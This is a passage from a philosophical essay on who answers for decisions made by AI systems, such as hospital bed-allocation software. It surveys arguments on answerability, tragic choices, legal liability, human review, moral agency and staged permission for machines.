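The difference between blame and explanation also affects whether people can volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever her robots do. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. Agreeing to take the blame cannot make a faultless commander blameworthy, just as saying that you deserve hatred does not make you deserve it. If she was at fault, she is to blame whether or not she agreed to be.

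Kiener thinks that someone involved in developing or using a machine can still make herself answerable for harm it causes. She would then owe the people harmed an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to keep it from happening again. Kiener compares this to a promise. When someone promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains a claim to that help and may waive it. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in being owed an answer, because it acknowledges that what happened to them matters morally. Only someone involved with the machine can provide this, since an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting.

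Kiener (2025) defends what he calls strict moral answerability, a duty to answer that does not depend on fault. He uses the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Few people would blame the driver, but many would think badly of him if he had nothing to say to the parents.

People may not volunteer to be answerable, so an institution might have to make it a condition of certain jobs. A hospital could require its medical director to agree, before taking the post, to answer for the bed software. This seems fairer than making her accept blame, but it would help the family only if she could find out what happened. If the software had recorded only a final score, she could not give the explanation she owed.

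### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict, so that something is wrong whatever the person does. His example is a physician who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. People may persuade themselves that such a choice was not tragic, or make it and live with the guilt. They may also pass it to someone else, but that person then bears the burden, as happens to workers who review disturbing posts for Facebook.

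A machine can take over the choice without suffering, as far as anyone can currently tell. Danaher thinks this makes delegation less painful, provided that people do not then trace responsibility back to whoever delegated the choice. He would allow it only for tragic choices and reliable systems, and he worries that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that handing over the decision may be blameless even when the decision itself is not. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic case. The second reply is plausible, but it weakens his claim about gaps. If the physician would have deserved no blame for saving the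 50-year-old, handing the choice to a machine leaves no gap in blame.

Managers could also describe an ordinary choice as tragic to avoid awkward questions. Danaher acknowledges this danger. He wants people to discuss a choice openly before anyone delegates it, and he wants social insurance for serious harms that nobody anticipated. But he also suggests that a system that hides how it weighs competing values may sometimes be better than a transparent one, because it spares people the burden of making the trade-off themselves. Schmitz and Bryson could hardly accept that. If the software hid its weights, the family could not learn why their relative lost the bed, and a reviewer might not notice that the software was counting a disability against patients. The hospital can protect its doctors without secrecy if the board publishes its rule, the director answers for it and nobody blames the doctor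 on duty.

### How the law could reach the hospital

Negligence law already covers people who did their best but still fell short. It applies an objective standard, which is the care a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. In England, for example, a learner driver must meet the standard of a competent driver, however hard she is trying. A hospital can therefore be negligent for testing its software less thoroughly than a reasonable hospital would, even if its managers believed they had done enough.

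If the hospital took proper care and the software still made a poor decision, the law might use something like vicarious liability. Under that rule, an employer pays when an employee wrongs somebody in the course of her work, even if the employer chose and supervised her carefully. The rule normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do while it is not a legal person. A legislature could extend the rule by asking whether a doctor who made the same decision with the same information would have been negligent. If so, the hospital would pay, whether or not the software can tell right from wrong.

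Such a rule would cost less than strict liability. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 diagnoses, 60 of the machine's 300 errors were ones that no competent doctor would have made. At £20,000 each, the hospital would pay £1.2 million instead of £6 million. That is less than the £2 million it would owe for its doctors' errors, so it would no longer have a financial reason to keep using doctors, who are less accurate. But the other 240 patients whom the machine misdiagnosed would get nothing, just as patients now get nothing when a doctor makes a blameless mistake and no other scheme covers them.

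### When a person checks the machine

Many institutions would rather have a person review the machine's decision before it affects a patient. Matthias illustrates a basic difficulty with this by discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He points out that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The hospital faces a milder version of the problem. If a doctor has time to read both patients' records and reconsider the choice, she is making the decision herself with the software as her adviser, but if she has only ten seconds, she may be doing little more than approving the software's choice.

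People also tend to trust machines too much. Danaher cites research on automation bias, including a study of aircraft cockpits, which suggests that people defer to a machine's recommendations to save mental effort. Schmitz and Bryson report the same tendency among some officials, and add that systems that communicate in ordinary language are more likely to sway them. Much of this research predates today's systems, and a hospital can't work out from a general tendency to defer how many errors its own staff would miss.

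Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose a doctor reviews all 10,000 of the machine's diagnoses and corrects half of its 300 mistakes, but also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,700 correct diagnoses. She removes 150 errors and adds 194, so 344 patients end up with a wrong diagnosis, up from 300. If she overturned only 1 per cent of the correct diagnoses, she would add 97 errors and the total would fall to 247. The hospital could find out whether review reduces errors by slipping known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many wrong diagnoses its reviewers correct and how many right ones they overturn.

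Oversight can be unfair to the reviewer even when it helps patients. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she could barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher's example is automated driving, where the user may take the blame for a crash although she had no say in the car's design. In the hospital, the person blamed might be a night doctor whose name appears on every order because the software requires a signature.

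Schmitz and Bryson try to rule this out by requiring that whoever answers for a decision have both discretion and something to lose. The night doctor has plenty to lose, but she has little discretion if she can neither see why the software chose one patient nor delay the order while she finds out. The dispute in Minas Gerais is also about discretion. If the platform really would not accept a higher severity score, it would be unfair to blame the doctors for the one it gave.

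### The last bed again

The instrument view deals well with the last bed if the hospital has prepared properly, because people can then answer for the decision without the software needing any moral agency. Suppose the board consults the public and adopts the rule of saving the most lives on average. The software gives the bed to the 38-year-old, and the 74-year-old dies. The medical director can tell the older patient's family which rule applied, why the board chose it and what chances of survival the software forecast. If the family thinks the rule is unjust, they can challenge the board.

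Suppose the older patient should have had a different bed at two that afternoon, but a clerk lost the request. A doctor who knew this might think the hospital owed the patient something, or at least stop to ask a colleague. The software only compares the two forecasts and sends the order to the porters. Its forecast is accurate and it has followed the board's rule. The director can fully explain the decision the next morning, but the patient may have died by then.

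Schmitz and Bryson's account of government helps explain why this is a problem. They accept that no set of instructions can cover every case, and that officials fill the gaps by interpreting their instructions, an ability the two attribute to moral agency. They would keep people with discretion in the organisation, so the software could pass unusual cases to a doctor and act only as an adviser on them. But it would first have to recognise those cases. Programmers can list warning signs, such as a lost request or a missing blood result, but they have to think of each one in advance, which is the difficulty List raised about the self-driving car.

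This is more serious when people can't correct the decision later. If a tax office's software collects too much money, an official can apologise and repay it. For decisions like who gets the last bed, the hospital needs good evidence that the software will hand over almost every case that the people who wrote its rule did not anticipate. That evidence is hard to get, because the people who design the tests may overlook the same cases.

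## Leave grave decisions to moral agents, and some of them to humans

Suppose the hospital gets the evidence it lacks, and years of trials show that the bed software detects the lost request, the missing blood result and every other oddity a good doctor would notice, and gives the bed to the patient she would have chosen. Most of the objections so far would then have little force. Some philosophers would still tell the hospital not to let the software decide, and they make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a grave decision should be the act of a moral agent, so a machine that isn't one should not make it, however well it would choose. The other is that certain decisions should stay with humans even if engineers build a machine that is a moral agent.

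### Acting for the right reasons

Much of the argument over the first claim concerns autonomous weapons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with using such weapons even if they decide as well as soldiers do. According to Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), they object because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

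The argument starts from the idea that it matters why a soldier kills as well as whom. Suppose a soldier hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members, but shoots only people the laws of war allow him to shoot. Most people would still rather he were not a soldier. Another soldier feels nothing about killing and follows the rules because he likes the work, and people tend to be uneasy about him too. Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon is like the second soldier. On the usual accounts, acting for a reason means acting from beliefs and desires, or treating some fact as counting in favour of what one does. They argue that software does neither, so an autonomous weapon could pick only legitimate targets without picking any of them because they were legitimate.

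They describe a strong reason against using these weapons, but other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary one, even though it would choose its victims without having a reason.

A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the argument "cuts both ways", because if most soldiers kill from evil motives, concern about motives favours the machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that machines are preferable to ordinary troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons.

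That preference makes sense if avoiding bad motives matters more than almost anything else. It is less obviously right if good motives also have value. Suppose doctors make 95 of every 100 bed decisions for good reasons and five out of favouritism, and the software would have chosen the same patients every time. The software is then better only if one badly motivated decision is more than 19 times as bad as a well motivated one is good. Few people have a settled view about that ratio. The patient who loses the bed also loses it whatever the doctor's motive, and may never learn what the motive was. Anyone who wants to persuade a hospital of the first claim therefore needs to explain what the patient loses when a machine decides.

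### Camilla's three options

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, tries to explain this with an example. Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees because her company is short of money. The choice is difficult, but it has a right answer, since the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger. Camilla has no time to work it out, and company policy lets her delegate the decision. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager or use the company's AI system.

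The coin is a bad choice because it will often be wrong and is not an agent of any kind. The assistant manager is reliable and can explain his decision. Semler stipulates that the AI system is also reliable, can give good reasons, and would pick the same employee that the assistant manager and Camilla would. The important remaining difference is that the assistant manager is a moral agent and the AI system is not, since on Semler's account no existing AI system is one.

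She thinks this is enough to make using the system wrong. When the assistant chooses whom to dismiss, he performs an action that can be right or wrong, whereas the system's choice is only behaviour, like a storm bringing down a tree. Camilla has replaced what ought to be a moral action with something that isn't one.

### Harmed or wronged

The same injury can give a person very different grounds for complaint, depending on what caused it. Semler imagines a man called Marcel who breaks his arm in a fall. If the wind knocked him over, he can't demand anything from it. If an angry passer-by pushed him, he can demand an apology, compensation and an admission that he did not deserve it. The wind only harmed Marcel, but the passer-by also wronged him. Like the wind, a robot vacuum cleaner that runs into a child can harm the child but not wrong them. People may say it did something wrong, but they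 mean that it malfunctioned, or that a person who did the same thing would have acted wrongly.

Suppose the employee who loses her job is Fabiana, and she believes the company should have dismissed her colleague instead. She has lost her income whoever made the choice. If the assistant chose, she can accuse him of failing in his duty to treat her fairly. If the AI system chose, Semler argues that she has no complaint to make, rather than a complaint with nobody to hear it, because the system had no duty to her.

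Semler argues that Fabiana has reason to mind this even though she has escaped being wronged, because if nobody can violate a right, nobody can respect it either. She compares this to someone who never makes promises and so never breaks one, but whose friends miss out on what promises would have given them. She also contrasts Fabiana's case with one in which the whole company fails and everyone loses their job, which is a misfortune but involves no unfair choice between employees. Fabiana's company did choose between them, and she had a right to a fair decision.

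The example shows less than it seems to. It assumes that the system picked the right employee, so if the assistant had made the same choice, Fabiana's accusation against him would have been false. She loses only the chance to make a complaint that would have failed and the assurance that someone considered her claims and treated her fairly. That assurance is probably worth having, but it is hard to believe that it would be worth much to her compared with the job.

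According to Semler, Camilla also loses something. Semler imagines a world in which machines are so accurate that people leave every moral decision to them and act only to set the machines up. She thinks this would be worse than the present world, partly because moral action is valuable in itself and partly because people who never make hard decisions become bad at making them. She does not claim that 101 moral actions are better than 100, so the first reason barely helps decide whether one hospital should hand over one kind of decision. The second is easier to apply, because if the software fails one night after running for ten years, the doctors who take over may never have chosen between two patients before.

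### Whether the deployer has wronged the victim

Semler argues that a complaint by Fabiana against Camilla would be about the wrong thing, even though Camilla is a moral agent and chose to use the system. Fabiana's grievance is that someone dismissed her by mistake, but she can fault Camilla only for leaving the matter to an algorithm. Holding the system's developers responsible too would not help, because none of them decided to dismiss Fabiana.

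This answer is not convincing in Camilla's own case. Semler accepts that delegating to a coin may mean committing oneself to act on how it lands. The same is true of the AI system if Camilla reads its output and signs the letter. Camilla has then dismissed Fabiana without weighing her claims, so Fabiana can object to the dismissal itself. Similarly, if a judge convicted a man because a coin came up heads, the man could object to the conviction as well as to the use of the coin.

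The answer is better when a machine carries out its own decision and nobody hears of the case until later. The bed software sends its order straight to the porters, and the hospital's board knows nothing about the 74-year-old or the 38-year-old. What a patient can complain about depends on how much the board decided in advance. Suppose it chose the rule of saving the most lives, and the software only forecast survival and did the arithmetic. The older patient can then object to the reason he lost the bed, by telling the board that its rule is unfair to him. But suppose the board bought a system that had learned its own way of weighing patients from thousands of past cases. Then perhaps nobody ever judged that his age should count for as much as it did. The board must still answer for buying the system, but Semler's point about the missing complaint applies to the weight given to his age.

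### When a machine may decide

Semler thinks machines may make some moral decisions. A calendar program that arranges someone's meetings has to put some people ahead of others, but little depends on it. People can also give up their claim to have a moral agent decide. Fabiana might prefer the AI system, or might care only about compensation if the dismissal turns out to be unjustified, but Camilla cannot make that choice for her. Semler also accepts Danaher's suggestion that it might be better to delegate some tragic choices to machines. In general, she would keep high-stakes and difficult decisions away from machines that are not moral agents. She thinks a ban on autonomous weapons would be reasonable on this ground, but that in many other fields the answer depends on the circumstances.

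The exception for consent matters because patients may care more about surviving than about who decides. All of Semler's examples assume that the machine chooses no better than a person. Suppose instead that on each of 1,000 nights two patients need one bed, and that 900 of the 2,000 patients survive if the software chooses but only 880 if doctors do. With doctors choosing, 20 more patients die, so each patient runs an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of death to have a moral agent decide. A patient could reasonably prefer the software's decision, and Semler would presumably let him consent to it.

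A single decision covers both patients, so if one wants the software and the other wants a doctor, one of them will get a decider they did not accept. A patient with a severe blood infection may also be too ill to say what she wants. The hospital would have to ask people beforehand, when nobody knows who will need the bed, and even then some would disagree with the majority. Consent therefore works much less well for allocating beds than for decisions that affect one person. Purves and his co-authors have a simpler answer, which is that saving enough lives can outweigh the reason against using the machine.

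### Moral agents that feel nothing

Suppose engineers build a machine that is a moral agent but has no felt experience, a combination that some philosophers think is impossible. Its choices would be moral actions and it could wrong people, so the objection to Camilla's AI system would not apply. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) uses the name Indifference for the view that there would then never be a reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker. Nobody has grounds for insisting on one of two equally good human doctors, so insisting on a human over an equally good machine might seem to be just prejudice in favour of our own species.

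Semler rejects Indifference and uses two cases to show where it goes wrong. In Mechanic, Mel's car has broken down and she needs to get home to a sick cat. The mechanic must decide whether to move her up the queue, weighing her need against other customers' needs. In Commander, an officer must decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks an unfeeling moral agent would be acceptable as the mechanic, because Mel needs only a working car and a fair hearing, but not as the commander, even if it made the same decision as a good human officer.

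Her explanation depends on two differences between an unfeeling agent and a human one:

- The unfeeling agent could wrong people, but they could not wrong it. Semler assumes, without defending it, that only a conscious being can be a moral patient.
- It would have no felt emotions. It could know that a broken promise hurts and count that as a reason to keep its word, but it would never itself have felt betrayed or guilty.

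The first difference would make relationships with such an agent one-sided, since the agent would have duties to people who had none to it. The second would make some relationships impossible. Semler describes a couple, Bert and Ernie. Bert behaves lovingly but feels nothing for Ernie. If Ernie found out, he would conclude that the relationship had never been what he thought it was. The differences also affect blame. A company that spills oil can pay compensation and review its safety procedures, but people may also want someone to feel bad about the spill, which a company cannot do.

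These considerations matter more for some jobs than others. A military unit depends on trust and on facing danger together, and people expect a commander to live with having sent someone to her death. Semler thinks jurors should always be human, because a jury should consist of the defendant's peers. She draws on an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that some decisions should be made by people who could be subject to such decisions themselves. In medicine, she thinks a machine that was a moral agent could handle a screening or a single appointment, but patients in long-term treatment might have reason to want a doctor who can feel the seriousness of their situation.

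If the order is the same, Eleanor's chances on the mission are no better under a commander with feelings, so it is unclear what she gains from having one. Danaher would also count the commander's guilt as a disadvantage. Semler is more persuasive about ongoing relationships like Bert and Ernie's, in which the other person's feelings are much of what each of them wants.

Soldiers might have a more specific reason to care who decides. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers implicitly agree to let enemy soldiers attack them, but only if those enemies can understand the value of a human life. They think a machine can't understand this because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. Using an autonomous weapon would therefore break the agreement and disrespect the soldier it kills. They acknowledge that this account of war is controversial. The argument also wouldn't apply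 to the hospital, because patients waiting for a bed have made no such agreement with their doctors.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), bases her case on duties that come with particular roles. A doctor has duties to her patients, and a judge has duties to the defendants in his court. If they leave their decisions to an AI system, they stop doing part of their job, even if they are clearly still responsible for those decisions.

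In Susienka's view, that person should bear "the moral weight" of the decision. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save him, he deserves a decision from somebody who understands what it means for his particular life and endorses it rather than merely passing it on. Susienka connects this to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons. She argues that an AI system cannot give this respect, even if every expert agrees with its decision, because it has no self-consciousness or emotion and does not share human vulnerability.

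She also complains that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few ways, and writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far. The software's 70 per cent forecast for the older patient is based on other patients, but so is a doctor's expectation that a man of his age with severe pneumonia will probably recover in intensive care. The doctor might notice something that the forecast leaves out. If the software also accounts for it, the only remaining complaint is that the patient wanted a person to notice it.

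The other half of Susienka's argument concerns the people who would otherwise decide. Judges who pass sentence must keep asking whether the law is just, and she fears that citizens who leave such decisions to machines will stop feeling responsible for their society. The hospital could face a small version of this problem, because doctors who never see who loses the bed have less occasion to ask whether saving the most lives is the right rule. This worry is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on recognition or feeling. But it doesn't mean a doctor must make every decision. The hospital could have its doctors review twenty of the software's decisions every month and report any they thought unjust.

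### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, whatever the law now says about human review. She leaves it to the public to decide which cases, but expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right. Semler, however, cites the same article by Huq as evidence that defenders of the right have had difficulty justifying it, and she argues only that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a human.

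The difference between a right and a reason matters when two people's interests conflict. If both patients have a right to a human decision, either can insist on a doctor, and the other must accept whatever extra danger that brings. In the example of the 1,000 nights, that means 20 more deaths. If there is only a reason to prefer a human, the hospital could decide that saving 20 lives outweighs it and use the software.

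Although Susienka speaks of a right, she accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world. She would not stop someone from choosing an AI judge, for example if their country's courts have a history of bias. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which she takes as a sign that people have lost trust in one another. The poll suggests that people's attachment to human decision-makers depends on how well they think those humans behave, but it was about legislators, so it does not show what patients would want.

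### Officials with no time

Real decision-makers often fall well short of the one Susienka describes. A court that hears forty bail applications in three hours has four and a half minutes for each, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may barely glance at a patient's record. It seems strange to say that the doctor has recognised this patient as an individual but that software that read every line of the record has not.

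Both philosophers can answer this. For Semler, a careless doctor is still a moral agent, so the patient she neglects has a genuine complaint against her. That is true, but the ability to wrong patients through inattention is a weak reason to prefer human deciders. For Susienka, a doctor who does not engage with the decision fails to show respect, just as the software does, so her argument does not support careless human decisions. A right to a human decision would therefore be worth little unless it included a right to some of that human's time. If reviewing two records properly takes twenty minutes, a hospital with thirty such choices a day needs ten hours of a doctor's time, which it must take from other patients.

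Like Schmitz and Bryson, Susienka expects people who sign off on a machine's decisions to defer to it. She adds that frequently overruling it would defeat the purpose of using it to save time. COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was not meant to be used alone, but she says it often has been. This is a good reason to doubt that a signature proves anyone has borne the weight of a decision, though someone with enough time and real power to refuse might still bear it.

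### Companies and courts feel nothing either

Companies and courts have no feelings, yet companies refuse insurance claims and close factories, and courts send people to prison. If List is right that some of these bodies are agents in their own right, then agents without feelings already make grave decisions, and it may seem unfair to exclude machines because they lack feelings too.

Semler replies that nobody asks a company to sit on a jury, and that when feelings matter, individual executives often take responsibility in the company's name. A jury has no feelings as a group, but each juror can feel bad about a mistaken verdict. A machine that was a moral agent without consciousness would have no members who could feel this.

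This works for a jury of twelve people who have all heard the evidence, but less well for List's three judges, whose court finds a defendant liable although each judge thinks he is not. The judges may all feel bad about the result, but none of them reached it. In a large insurance company, one employee may write the rules for refusing claims, another may enter the patient's details, and a third may send the letter. All of them have feelings, but perhaps none has ever considered whether this patient should get the treatment. Susienka can consistently say that the company fails the patient too, since she thinks respect is missing when responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody feels it. But then she is objecting to a way of making decisions that was common long before AI, and a hospital that replaced such a procedure with software might not take anything away from its patients.

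### What the two claims imply for the last bed

Under the first claim, the imagined hospital's arrangement appears to be wrong, because the stakes are very high, neither patient agreed to it, and the software is not a moral agent. The exception for tragic choices makes this less clear. If neither patient has the better claim to the bed, the choice may be tragic, and Semler might let the software make it. If one of them does have the better claim, the case is like Camilla's and a person should decide. The hospital would therefore need a doctor to compare the patients' claims, which is most of the work of making the decision, before it knew who should decide.

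A more workable requirement is that moral agents settle the considerations that decide a case. On an ordinary night, the board has already done this by choosing and publishing its rule. The software may apply that rule because a patient who loses can dispute the reason. When the rule does not cover something, such as the clerk's lost request, a doctor should decide, even if the software would have reached the same answer. In practice this is close to what Schmitz and Bryson recommend, although they want people to settle contested policies for the sake of accountability and stability, not so that patients have someone who can wrong them.

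The second claim gives the hospital a weaker reason to insist on a human. Whoever chooses between the two patients doesn't need a relationship with either of them, and if one were her own patient, that would be a reason for somebody else to choose. By Semler's test, allocating the bed is more like a single screening than like years of treatment, so a machine that was a moral agent could probably do it.

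Susienka would be harder to satisfy, because a life is at stake and hospitals have duties of care to both patients. She could accept the software as a compromise if it saved enough lives, but it would not be enough for a doctor to tell the older patient's family that the computer had chosen someone else. The doctor could bear the weight of the decision only if she had read both records and agreed with the choice, so she would need the power to stop the order and enough time to use it.

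## Moral agency by degrees, and admission by stages

Both of those claims depend on telling moral agents apart from everything else. Some philosophers doubt that a single line separates the two and think a machine can have more or less of what makes a person a moral agent. Some of them would let a machine make more decisions as it shows more of these qualities. List asked for a "modicum" of moral agency without saying how to measure one, so a scale would fill a gap in his proposal. Several scales exist, but they measure different things.

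### From wristwatches to adults

Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, starts very low:

- An ethical impact agent does things that have good or bad consequences. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine checks the account and pays out the right amount.
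- An explicit ethical agent can pick out what matters ethically in many kinds of situation, and can find a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (states such as beliefs and aims, which are about something). A normal adult is the standard example.

The bed software is an impact agent because it helps one patient and harms another. If programmers prevent it from lowering a patient's score because of an irrelevant disability, it becomes an implicit agent as well. It would be an explicit agent only if it could notice that a clerk had lost the older patient's earlier request, see why that might matter, and weigh it against the younger patient's chances.

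Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents, which would be useful and might be possible to build. He would judge their competence one area at a time. Since people often disagree about the right answer, he puts more trust in asking a machine to justify its decisions than in counting how often it agrees with humans. Even a competent machine may not be the right one to decide. For example, someone might prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot would choose well. But Moor thinks a robot might have distributed aid more fairly in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, when the human relief effort was dangerously incompetent.

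Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen assess moral agency in machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific, describing Wallach's view, explains that a hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Allen's *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010) sets out three levels without sharp boundaries between them. A machine has operational morality when its designers have foreseen nearly every situation it will meet and chosen the acceptable responses for it. It has functional morality when it works in a more open setting and must itself detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. The third level is full moral agency, which humans have.

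Two dimensions make the problem with the bed software easier to see. It has the authority to send a patient to intensive care, but it is sensitive only to two survival forecasts. The hospital could make it more sensitive or give it less authority. The second remedy is usually cheaper, but it is easy to overlook on Moor's scale, where the only way to improve is to move up.

### Agency without a mind

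*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets a much lower bar. An agent must be interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Software that allocates hospital beds would meet all three criteria if it read new records, moved patients up the list as the hours passed, and revised its own weights based on which patients survived.

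Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders suggest defining a threshold on what observers can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were that no patient waits more than six hours for a bed, a single longer wait would make the software evil, and most doctors would soon fail the same test.

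Whether something counts as an agent also depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use this point against the proposal. A program may look adaptable to its users while its designer can see a fixed table controlling everything it does. They argue that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for it.

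Floridi and Sanders do not claim that their agents are responsible for anything or have minds. Their account helps describe harm that nobody intended. It gives a hospital little help in deciding which software to admit, because software could meet all three criteria without ever judging that a choice was wrong.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe levels of agency with increasingly demanding requirements. A bacterium has basic agency because it adjusts to its surroundings to survive. Autonomous agency requires setting one's own goals, having worthwhile options, and being able to examine and revise one's values. Moral agency requires being able to guide one's conduct by moral duties, which a bear stealing food from campers cannot do.

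They illustrate Moor's levels with a toaster. An ordinary toaster can burn your hand, and a better one has a warning light. A third might switch on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people, but it would still only make toast and operate a light. Formosa and colleagues think a machine could be a limited moral agent only if it could reason ethically across a wide range of new cases. A hospital may not need that range. Software that judged bed allocation superbly and understood nothing else would be a poor moral agent by their standard, but it could be the best available judge of who should get a bed.

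### Able to do wrong, but not to blame

Semler's account has two thresholds. An agent's acts can be morally wrong if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts. To deserve blame for those acts, it must also be able to respond to moral reasons and understand how they apply to what it does. A lion does nothing wrong when it kills a gazelle, but a girl who punches a classmate does, although she may be too young to be fully responsible. Semler also places Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in *Of Mice and Men*, between the two thresholds, because he knows to some extent that the harm he does is wrong.

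Semler agrees that someone like Suzie can be partly responsible, but argues that there are no degrees in whether an act can be right or wrong. She also points out that an adult can do wrong without being responsible for it. If someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong even though Kanav is not to blame. On this account, Moor's first three kinds are not moral agents unless they have mental states, and better behaviour alone would not change that.

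Because of the middle group, responsibility problems may not shrink steadily as machines improve. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe walks off with the money, only the manager has done wrong. If an official puts a child in charge of welfare payments and the child shares them out unfairly, Semler thinks both the appointment and the unfair payments are wrongs. The official is to blame for the appointment, but nobody is fully to blame for the payments. A machine that developed from something like the giraffe into something like the child would become more of a moral agent, but it would also open a responsibility gap. The hospital would then have more reason to name a person who answers for the results.

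### Asking which practices a machine may join

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that philosophers should stop debating what machines really are. They think the two sides often use different concepts of moral agency without noticing, and that settling the dispute would not tell anyone what to do with a particular machine. They would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, based on the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do and the wider effects on society. For very advanced machines, they suggest a comparison with children, who are given more responsibility as they grow up.

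This breaks the hospital's one large question into smaller ones, which it can answer without deciding whether the software is a moral agent. The hospital might let the software rank patients but not send orders to the porters. Staff might consult it when they review a death, without letting it vote on whether anyone was at fault.

Before letting the software contribute to a review, the hospital would still have to find out whether it could give the real grounds for its choice and whether criticism would change what it did next. These abilities are close to the ones philosophers were arguing about. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal gives the hospital a better reason to investigate them and lets it focus only on those that matter for the job.

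### Ten criteria for language models

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) lists what to look for. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral agency and asks whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would. One example is a driverless bus that gives a wheelchair user longer to board on a snowy day. Critics may call this moral fakery, like an actor playing a virtuous man. Brophy accepts the comparison, provided the actor always does what a virtuous man would do.

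| Criterion | What the system should do | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Choose within the range of defensible human judgement | Expert panels rate its choices |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the relevant details of a case | Panels rate its answers to varied cases |
| Normative integrity | Keep to its stated values and resist bias | Audit its training data and compare its answers with those values |
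| Metaethical awareness | Recognise reasonable moral disagreement | See whether it admits uncertainty in contested cases |
| Systemic resilience | Keep its standards under attack or strain | Try to trick or overload it |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Combine other results with user surveys |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction | Time how quickly and fully it changes |
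| Partial transparency | Give people usable reasons | Rate the reasons for clarity, consistency and usefulness |
| Functional autonomy | Work without constant supervision | Count the tasks it completes unaided |
| Moral imagination | Find sound answers to new dilemmas | Judge its answers to unfamiliar cases |

Resilience, corrigibility and functional autonomy are the easiest to score, at least on a fixed set of tests. Brophy cautions that resilience and corrigibility become hard to measure precisely in open-ended, real-world settings. A hospital could also check part of normative integrity by changing only a patient's disability and seeing whether the ranking changes. Concordance can also be scored, but the score depends on who sits on the panel, and the British ventilator survey showed how much people differ. Trustworthiness is mostly a sum of the other scores, so scoring it separately would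 count them twice.

Partial transparency is more doubtful. Brophy would accept what he calls "sound confabulation", a good justification that the model produces after the decision and that may not describe how the model reached it. He notes that people often justify their decisions this way too. Such a justification helps a reviewer decide whether the choice was defensible, but it could mislead the older patient's family, who want to know why he lost the bed and might hear a respectable reason that played no part in the decision.

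Moral imagination, which is needed to handle the lost request, is probably the hardest capacity to score, because a panel can test only the cases it has thought of.

### How people gain powers

Societies already let people take on dangerous tasks in stages. In Britain a learner may drive on public roads only with a qualified driver beside her. After passing a test she may drive alone, but she loses her licence if she collects six penalty points in the first two years. A newly qualified doctor spends her first year with provisional registration, and senior doctors let her do more unsupervised as they see her do it well. In England a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands what it involves, so she may be able to agree to a vaccination but not to major surgery. Courts can still override a teenager who refuses life-saving treatment.

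Nobody in these cases waits for a theory of moral agency. Permission covers particular tasks, and supervisors can withdraw it.

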